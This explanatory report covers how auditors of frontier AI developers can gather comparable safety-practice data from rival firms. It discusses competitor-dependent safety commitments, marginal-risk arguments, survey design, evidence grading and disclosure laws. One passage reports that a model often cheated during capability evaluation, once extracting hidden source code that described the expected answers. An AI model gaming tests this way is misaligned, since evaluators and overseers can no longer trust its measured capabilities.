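# How Third-Party Auditors of AI Developers Can Obtain Safety-Practice Data from Competing Firms

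## Why an audit of one developer needs data from its competitors

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside organisation examines how the company finds and reduces the risks of its own systems. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish a good deal about their testing and safeguards, but keep much of the supporting detail private, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. An auditor examines that detail, usually under a contract with the developer.

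This works tolerably well when the company makes claims about itself, but comparative claims are harder to audit. A developer may argue that its protections are as good as anyone's, or that one more powerful model adds little danger to a world that already has several. An auditor can test such claims only with facts about other companies, which the audited developer (the company that hired the auditor) cannot supply. A comparator is a competing developer that has no contract with the audited developer covering the audit. The auditor lacks comparator data, meaning information about a comparator's safety practices in a form that allows a fair comparison with the audited developer's own. Safety practices are the things a developer does to find or reduce risk, such as testing a model before release, reporting incidents, or guarding the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained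 model) against theft.

### What the audit contract gives the auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with more than forty authors from audit bodies, universities and think tanks, defines an audit in two parts. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims by confirming whether specific statements are true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. The auditor also evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, by measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Both parts require "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

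An auditor assesses a developer against its own stated policies, the applicable regulations, and industry best practice. An auditor who has worked inside only one developer has just the public statements of the others for comparison, which is a weak basis for judging whether the client meets, exceeds or falls short of industry practice. The auditor can check compliance with the company's own policies against its internal records, but several developers have policies that depend partly on what their competitors do, which those records are not enough to establish.

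Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At this level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risk across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. All four levels depend on what the auditor knows about the company under audit, so even an AAL-4 audit of Anthropic could leave the auditor knowing no more about Google DeepMind than the public does.

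According to Brundage and colleagues, an auditor's access to a developer can include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Developers currently grant such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. But these contracts bind only the parties who sign them. A developer has no right to inspect a competitor's security controls, so it cannot give that right to its auditor.

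Two recent reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their developers, show how the data available to an auditor can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed two weeks later, used a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, all supplied by Anthropic. That review was part of an investigation that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, lasted eleven weeks and covered only Anthropic.

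Access of this kind is worth having because it lets an auditor correct a developer's public claims in ways that outsiders cannot. In its public report, Anthropic put the acceleration of its AI progress at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the episode, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

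An auditor can check much of what a developer claims about safety in the same way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that various safeguards, including monitoring and the review of code changes, are likely to limit harm from models used inside the company. The evidence for these claims concerns Anthropic's own models and systems, so an auditor knows to ask Anthropic for it, even if it turns out to be thin or misleading.

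### Commitments that depend on what rivals do

The clearest case of a policy that depends on what other companies do is Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. In the introduction, Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on many developers, and that if one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it would do if they did the same. Appendix A contains the commitments that depend on competitors, in three scenarios.

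"Anthropic in the lead" applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It delays development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The "Competitors have strong safety measures" condition applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has built, or will soon build, a highly capable model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then commits to meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can assess that level, and to delay its own work until it does.

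"General upleveling" is a milder commitment about individual safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own equivalent, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match that standard. Anthropic does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

Anthropic admits in the appendix that it expects to often know too little to tell whether a scenario applies, and that it will then have to rely on its own judgment. The policy contains no test for what counts as "clear" or "strong" evidence.

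Every scenario requires positive evidence before the commitment takes hold, so the commitment lapses when that evidence is missing. The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures requires evidence about all the relevant developers, so a single one that keeps its safety case private can leave the condition unmet, however open the others are. A rival's secrecy has the same effect in the scenario where Anthropic leads, since Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody else is close if it cannot see how close they are. Even an entirely sincere company would have fewer binding duties the less it knew about its competitors.

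The appendix leaves Anthropic free to hold back a model even where none of the scenarios applies, and Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in such cases. It also hopes that rivals will invest in demonstrations of safety that outsiders can read. But an auditor can't check compliance against a freedom to be cautious, and the rivals decide whether to make that investment.

These questions became practical in November 2026. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and development. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled or is expected to double, the doubling plausibly owes much to automated research, and further acceleration seems likely to follow. In a 10 November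 filing with the US securities regulator, quoted by Zinner, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. In documentation dated 9 November for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The filing gives no date for the expected models, so it is hard to tell how imminent they are.

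An auditor can examine Anthropic's pace of progress from inside the company, because the policy compares Anthropic's recent pace with its own past pace and with what it would expect without AI's help. According to The Indian Express, METR did this and estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capability had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). To determine whether Anthropic is *in the lead*, the auditor also needs something like the same measurement at every serious competitor.

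Public products are a poor substitute for data from competitors. The models behind the acceleration described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were unreleased, and three of them, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. An auditor who looked only at Anthropic's products would have missed them, and there is little reason to think its rivals' products reveal more. OpenAI has announced that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, which gives an auditor a target date but little information about what OpenAI's internal models can do now. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A rival could give the same reason for withholding its own evidence.

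Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause like this could be a delay under either of the first two scenarios of Appendix A, or a precaution that no scenario requires. An auditor checking compliance would want to know which, because the two scenarios set different conditions for ending the delay, and both conditions depend on facts about other companies. If Anthropic is holding back because it leads, it may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it is holding back because competitors have better protections, it has to match those protections first.

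### Arguments that a model adds little risk

A developer makes a marginal risk argument when it claims that its models add little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework as of October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Safety work often compares risk with a baseline, but a competitor's product is an unusual one. As the brief notes, it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline has had more deaths.

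OpenAI's version is in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need at each level of capability. Under the April 2025 edition, the latest when Williams and colleagues wrote, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires if another developer's model has high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own protection "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support the claim. Checking whether OpenAI remains more protective than the other developer requires information about both companies' safeguards.

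An auditor should read such a clause in the version in force at the time, since companies often revise these documents. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In November, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* cited a TechCrunch report that the company was considering another update.

Anthropic's current rules on marginal risk are more procedural than OpenAI's. They apply when Anthropic determines that AI systems such as its own impose a high absolute level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other systems unavoidably pose risk. The Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months, must then contain a competitive landscape analysis setting out what Anthropic knows about how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors.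 The report must also explain how the comparison affected Anthropic's risk assessment, what benefits the company sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this justification plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of external reviewers. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

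The policy requires Anthropic to report "what we know" about competitors, but doesn't require it to gather more information. A short, candid analysis that admitted to knowing very little would comply. Approval by the board and the trust adds reviewers, but they would be reading the same incomplete analysis.

External reviewers are in a similar position, because the policy gives them no access to competitors. Anthropic sends them the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or its legal rights require, expects to answer some follow-up questions, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers can comment on whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, which is one of the topics a review must address. A reviewer who finds the competitive landscape analysis unsupported can, and probably should, say so in writing, but cannot fix it. Current reports do cover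 marginal risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, thezvi welcomed that edition's treatment of both absolute risk and the risk added "given everyone else exists".

To test one of these arguments, an auditor would need enough information to check its reasoning, which Williams and colleagues break into three steps. First, the developer has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, which is difficult even for its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Public claims about a rival's model may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that do not match.

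Next, the developer has to show that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards. Some safeguards don't visibly affect a model's behaviour, and companies keep others confidential for security or commercial reasons. Different techniques can also achieve the same result, so a rival that doesn't use a particular technique may still have an equivalent safeguard. Overrating a rival's model and underrating its safeguards both give the developer a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

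The last step is to show that weaker safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Comparator data helps less here because the step also depends on how the harm comes about, so an auditor with excellent data on every competitor could still reject the argument. Williams and colleagues give the example of harm to users' mental health, which probably grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. A second such model would add to the harm even if the first was just as poorly protected. Two models with slightly different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone, and small increases in risk that each look acceptable can add up.

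An audit that covered only absolute risk, and left the comparison with competitors to the developer, would confirm the danger but leave unexamined part of the case for accepting it. The marginal risk rules apply precisely when absolute risk across the industry is high and the company wants to proceed anyway. The narrower audit has some merit, since Anthropic commits to analysing absolute risk for each threat in any case, and to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its marginal contribution may be limited.

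The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, does not settle the matter either. According to Williams and colleagues, its sixth commitment seems to let a developer use open models, whose weights anyone can download, as a comparison when deciding how well to secure its own model. They find it less clear whether a developer may use competitors as a baseline for its other safety measures. An auditor can test an open model without asking its developer for anything, but can examine a closed competitor's internal safeguards only if that competitor cooperates.

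The table sets out what each kind of claim requires.

| Claim by the audited developer | Comparator data the auditor needs | Consequence of not having it |
|---|---|---|
| Its safeguards meet industry best practice | What several competitors actually do about the same risk at the same time | The auditor can describe the client's practice but cannot place it in the industry |
| It has, or lacks, a significant lead (Anthropic, Appendix A) | The capability of rivals' unreleased models and how soon they will reach the threshold | The duty to delay may never take hold, or may end on a guess |
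| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures (Anthropic, Appendix A) | A safety argument, with its evidence, from every developer at or near the threshold | One silent competitor can leave the condition unmet |
| No competitor has a clearly better safeguard at similar cost (Anthropic, Appendix A) | The measured effect of the rival's safeguard and what it costs to run | The client has no duty to catch up, and the auditor cannot tell whether it should |
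| Its model adds little risk to what rivals already pose | The rival model's capabilities, safeguards and number of users | Part of the case for going ahead rests on the client's word |
| It remains more protective than the rival after relaxing its safeguards (OpenAI, April 2025) | The strength of both companies' safeguards on the same measure | Nobody outside the two companies can confirm the ranking |

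## What makes safety data from different firms comparable

Once auditors know which facts they need about competitors, they have to word their questions so that every company interprets them the same way. Asking "Do you test your models as much as our client does?" won't work, because one rival may count tests while another counts staff hours, and both can truthfully say yes.

In an invented example, an auditor of developer D compares it with five other firms, A, B, C, E and F. The auditor chooses one measure, the share of model releases that outsiders tested before launch. D reports 80%, A 60%, B 70% and C 90%. E and F do not answer, which raises separate problems. On these figures, D is ahead of A and B and behind C, provided all four companies counted the same things.

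### What "testing as much" can mean

People often confuse four properties of a safety practice: whether it exists, how much it covers, how well it works, and how quickly the company applies it. D's 80% measures only coverage, so a developer that commissioned a hasty test of every release would score 100% even though it might learn very little from the tests.

The easiest question to ask firms is whether a safety practice exists. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, surveyed nine developers with the same questions and received five replies. One question was whether the company had commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before release. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said no, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said yes. Meta named eight outside organisations. Anthropic named one,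 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and referred readers to its published documents for the rest. This difference may reflect how fully each company filled in the form more than how much testing took place.

A yes also reveals little about how well the testing works. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had, but a coverage measure would still count Astra as tested. Time is only a rough guide to quality, since an experienced team may find more in four days than a novice would in 20. The auditor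 would learn more from what the testers found and what the developer then fixed.

Speed matters because a model can be in wide use inside a company well before the public sees it. When the Future of Life Institute asked whether outside tests had finished before or after broad internal deployment, one company answered "before" and another "after". D's measure would treat the two companies the same, even though staff at the second had been using a model that outsiders had not finished testing.

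### The fields of a data request

Once the auditor has decided to measure coverage, they can write a request that leaves each company less room for interpretation. In the invented example, the request might read as follows.

| Field | What the auditor asks each developer for |
|---|---|
| Practice | Tests for dangerous capabilities, run by an outside organisation using methods it chose itself |
| Models and period | Every model or update released to the public between 1 October 2025 and 30 September 2026 |
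| Numerator | The number of releases for which this testing finished before launch |
| Denominator | The number of major releases and, separately, of minor updates, under the auditor's definition of each |
| Test method | For each test, the version tested, the access given, the working days allowed and the scoring rule |
| Date | The day on which the figures were correct |
| Evidence grade | The documents or outside confirmation behind each figure, from which the auditor assigns the grade |

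"Tested by outsiders" can mean several kinds of work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests, from robustness work, in which they apply their own methods. Outsiders may also supply only expertise or labor for a test the developer wants done. The request in the table counts only robustness work. A company that also counted hired help would report a higher figure for the same amount of independent scrutiny.

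Auditors also need to define independence, though a definition may still leave room for interpretation. The Future of Life Institute defined independent testers as those with no financial or governance ties to the company. Google DeepMind answered that it had commissioned such testing, but explained that it pays its testers and takes measures to keep payment from depending on their conclusions. It evidently did not regard paying testers as a financial tie. OpenAI listed METR and the US and UK government institutes as having no financial ties to it, but left three other testers off that list. An auditor who accepted only unpaid testers could therefore get a much lower count from both companies, so the request should say whether paid testers count as independent.

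**The models and period.** The same survey asked about each company's most capable public model, but the form listed outdated models. It named GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind about Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fixed period avoids this confusion and stops a company from choosing its best-tested model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, and assessed each company as a whole, including its most capable internal models. Four weeks would be too short for D's measure, because some developers might release nothing in that time.

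A company may also have several versions of the same practice. In an earlier survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) told companies whose whistleblowing policies varied by region to answer based on the policy that applied most widely. The rule loses some detail, but without it each company could describe its most generous policy.

Firms' testing rates are comparable only if they define the numerator and denominator the same way. Firm D's 80% means that outsiders tested 8 of its 10 major releases. D also issued ten minor updates in the same period, and outsiders tested none of them. If the auditor counts those updates, D's rate falls to 8 of 20, or 40%, and D drops from second place to last among the four firms that answered.

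That would be unfair to D unless the auditor recounted the others as well. Suppose C's 90% means 9 of 10 major releases, and C also issued two minor updates, both untested. Counting those updates, C's share would be 9 of 12, or 75%, and its lead over D would grow from 10 points to 35. On major releases alone, C and D differ by one tested model, which is a weak basis for ranking them.

Both ways of counting are defensible. Outside tests of every small update might waste the testers' time, but the developer usually decides which updates are small. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it considered Gemini 3.0 Pro its last "new" flagship for the purposes of its safety framework, although 3.1 Pro had followed. Elsewhere in the same survey, it linked to the 3.1 Pro model card to describe the tests on its "last release of a new model". An auditor's denominator would include 3.1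 Pro under the second answer but not under the first.

The auditor should therefore define "major release" itself and ask for raw counts, so that it can recalculate the percentages under a different definition. Brundage and colleagues recommend more generally that auditors set their own metrics and criteria rather than only check those a company has chosen.

The numerator has a similar weakness, because the model that outsiders tested may differ slightly from the one the company released. Google DeepMind reported very minor fine-tuning changes (small adjustments from further training) between the version of 3.1 Pro it used in its final safety evaluations and the public one. An auditor could reasonably count such a release as tested, but should apply the same tolerance to every firm.

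**The test method.** A Canadian government guide, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, to repeat it. For example, others would need to know what access the testers had. OpenAI reported giving some testers a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind reported switching off the relevant safety filters for its testers, which is a lower level of access on the survey's scale. If a model still refuses some requests, its testers may underestimate what it could do for someone who got around the refusals.

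Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. Facts about governance usually stay accurate longer than facts about how a model behaves. D's share of tested releases goes out of date with its next major release, so a figure from March and a figure from September should not be compared without their dates.

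### Grading the evidence

Two companies can fill in every field identically and still deserve different degrees of belief. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose apply to whole audits, but an auditor can grade a single figure in much the same spirit, according to who stands behind it:

- *Public statement:* the developer has published the figure.
- *Private self-report:* the developer has given the figure to the auditor, who has not checked it.
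- *Third-party attestation:* an outside organisation with relevant access confirms the figure.
- *Direct test by the auditor:* the auditor has measured or checked the figure itself.

The order is only approximate. A private reply may contain more detail than a published one, but a company may take more care over a public claim because outsiders can challenge it. The grade also doesn't measure relevance. An auditor can test a rival's released model directly and still not know whether outsiders tested it before launch.

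Attestations also vary a good deal. METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text. METR said this requirement changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An auditor who relies on such an attestation should record the approval terms next to the grade.

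In the invented example, the auditor can inspect D's contracts and test reports and count the tested releases itself. For A, B and C, it has only private self-reports. This puts D at a disadvantage, because the auditor may exclude a doubtful test from D's total while its rivals' doubtful tests still count. To fix this, the auditor could send D the same form as the other firms, compare all the self-reports, and state separately how closely D's answers matched the records it inspected. If the auditor found that D had overstated its share, it would have some reason to doubt the other self-reports, but no basis for correcting them by the same amount.

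### How much the test method can change a result

Two measurements from 2026 show how much a result can depend on the method. Both assess capability (what a model can do) rather than how safely its developer behaves. They are useful here because the testers published enough detail for outsiders to see how each choice of method affected the result.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the same day. Each score came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed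 long conversations, using features OpenAI had designed for the model.

Those were Astra's best scores in each harness, and they came from different settings for how much the model reasons. When both harnesses used the same setting, the gap ranged from about 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred harness, well above its best score in the standard one.

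According to ARC Prize, the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the tools its own developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had itself published the comparison without that caveat. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that Sol, the older model, also did much better when it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. Some of Astra's apparent lead therefore came from the difference in harnesses.

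The scoring rule can matter even more. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

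METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Two developers with equally capable models could have reported time horizons that differed more than twentyfold if they had treated cheating differently.

Safeguards pose the same problem. Suppose D and C each report the share of harmful requests that their models refuse. The figures depend on which requests each company tried, how persistently its testers rephrased them, and whether a partly helpful answer counted as a refusal. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test often reveals biases in scoring and surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. The auditor could ask both companies to run a common test as well as their own preferred test, and to label the results clearly. ARC Prize now does something similar by reporting scores from both harnesses. Running both tests costs more, and the common test may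 suit one company's model better than the other's, but the auditor can at least see when the ranking depends on the choice of test.

### The price of a standard form

A standard form makes safety data from different firms much easier to compare. Each company answers the same questions, the auditor can repeat them later, and a missing answer is obvious. The Future of Life Institute kept its survey largely unchanged between editions so that results could be compared over time. But a company that knows what the form measures can work specifically on those things to improve its results.

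D, for instance, could raise its score to 100% by buying a two-day test for each of its two untested major releases. The same money might pay for a longer examination of its most capable model, which could do more for safety but would leave the score at 80%. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and recommend a standard process in which auditors can still choose their methods and adjust the scope, with criteria protected against gaming. Asking about the length and findings of each test would show that D had raised its score with short tests, but it would also lengthen the form and give rivals another reason to ignore it.

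Standard forms can also miss safeguards that their designers did not expect. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to select which of a list of safeguards they applied to models in internal use. OpenAI selected none and referred to its previous answer, which described a system that monitors its internal coding agents by reviewing their full conversations and reasoning. Anyone who counted only the ticked boxes would have given OpenAI no credit for that system. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue factors such as safety culture. Comparisons can also omit important practices for lack of data. For example, the institute left out spending on the protection of model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

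Evaluators have yet to agree on how flexible report templates should be. Discussion notes published by UK AISI list this as an open question because the templates would have to cover a wide range of evaluations. A short compulsory core with room for additions seems the best compromise. SecureBio takes roughly this approach, following AEF-1 in every assessment and adding its own principles.

The auditor of D would mainly ask for raw counts, dates and test details, then ask an open question about safeguards the form missed. If B replied that outsiders test its models throughout training, which its 70% does not reflect, the auditor should describe and grade that practice beside the 70%. Adding percentage points for it would require a judgment about its value that the other companies had no chance to contest.

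## What the public record shows without asking

An auditor can learn a fair amount about a competing firm even if it never responds to requests. The main sources are safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will identify and control catastrophic risks, and system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports, as Anthropic does, and accounts of incidents. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its models that it has disrupted, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's researchers also read research papers, testimony to governments, interviews with executives and press reports. Investigative reporting was an important source because journalists had uncovered practices that companies kept quiet about.

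Most of this material has the evidence grade "public statement". Developers choose most of what goes into it, but the law now requires the largest ones to include certain information.

### What the law makes developers publish

| Rule | What outsiders can read | What the developer may remove |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments | Material whose release would harm trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
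| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A transparency report on each such model, by the time of its deployment. Large developers also publish their safety protocols | Probably the same material, since the amended Act largely follows California's law |
| Measure 10.2 of the EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the developer's safety framework and of its reports on individual models | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

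California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the framework must cover governance, mitigation and cybersecurity, and must assess catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. Outsiders otherwise see very little about internal use.

Much of a transparency report is basic information, such as a model's release date and supported languages. Large developers must also disclose whether third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and they can publish all of this information in an ordinary system card.

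These reports could help the auditor of D, the invented developer whose rivals E and F did not reply. If E and F are large developers under California's law, the auditor can count their transparency reports to see how many new or substantially modified models they released, then count how many of those reports mention outside evaluators. Dividing the second count by the first gives a share that is only roughly comparable to D's reported 80%, because the reports need not follow the auditor's definitions of an outside test or a major release.

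SB 53 also creates records that the auditor won't see. Developers must send catastrophic risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers generally have 15 days to report an incident and that the reports are exempt from public records requests. An auditor who finds no published incidents at a rival has therefore learned little about whether it had any.

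New York's Act will probably add little for a company that already complies in California. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment adopted California's definition of a large developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents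 but omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts. An auditor should still check whether the Act's redaction clause matches California's.

The European Code gives the public less information than either state law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, they publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the AI Act associates with the most capable models. The summary of a model report must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories can skip this summary for a model that counts as at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

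Trade secrets are probably the most troublesome ground for redaction, because a developer could treat its testing methods as one and remove the details needed to compare results. California requires the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. An auditor can log those descriptions to track what is missing and what to ask for if the rival later agrees to talk.

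A framework that a developer is legally required to publish deserves a little more trust than a blog post. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Ratings built from published documents

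Comparing a dozen frameworks on the same questions is slow, but auditors can start from existing ratings. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only the frameworks. Its July 2025 ratings used 65 criteria, scored from 0% for a principle the framework does not mention to 100% for exemplary treatment (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%.

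In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI extended the exercise to twelve companies, using weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so its website is the better source for current scores, but the paper is still valuable for its detail. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, the passages supporting it, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so an auditor who disagrees with a score can find the passage or reasoning they dispute.

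The paper's "peer ceiling" may be the most useful figure for an auditor. It is the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, and it gives "industry best practice" a definite meaning, at least for written commitments. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, so a client without one could truthfully claim to match most of the industry and still be far behind the best of it.

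Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also caution that their scoring involves subjective judgment and records only whether a commitment is present, not its quality.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from risk assessment to current harms. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mainly from public documents, and used a company survey to fill some of the gaps. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, each in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

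The overall scores below run from 0 to 4.3, as in American university grades.

| Developer | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety Frameworks, July 2026 | Information Sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D |
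| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F | D- |

The institute's report lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text, which is a good reason to use the numerical scores and ignore small differences. Changes in scores between editions also need careful interpretation because the institute added two indicators on current harms and a new member joined the panel. Large gaps are more informative. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework, which an auditor can confirm without relying on anyone's grading.

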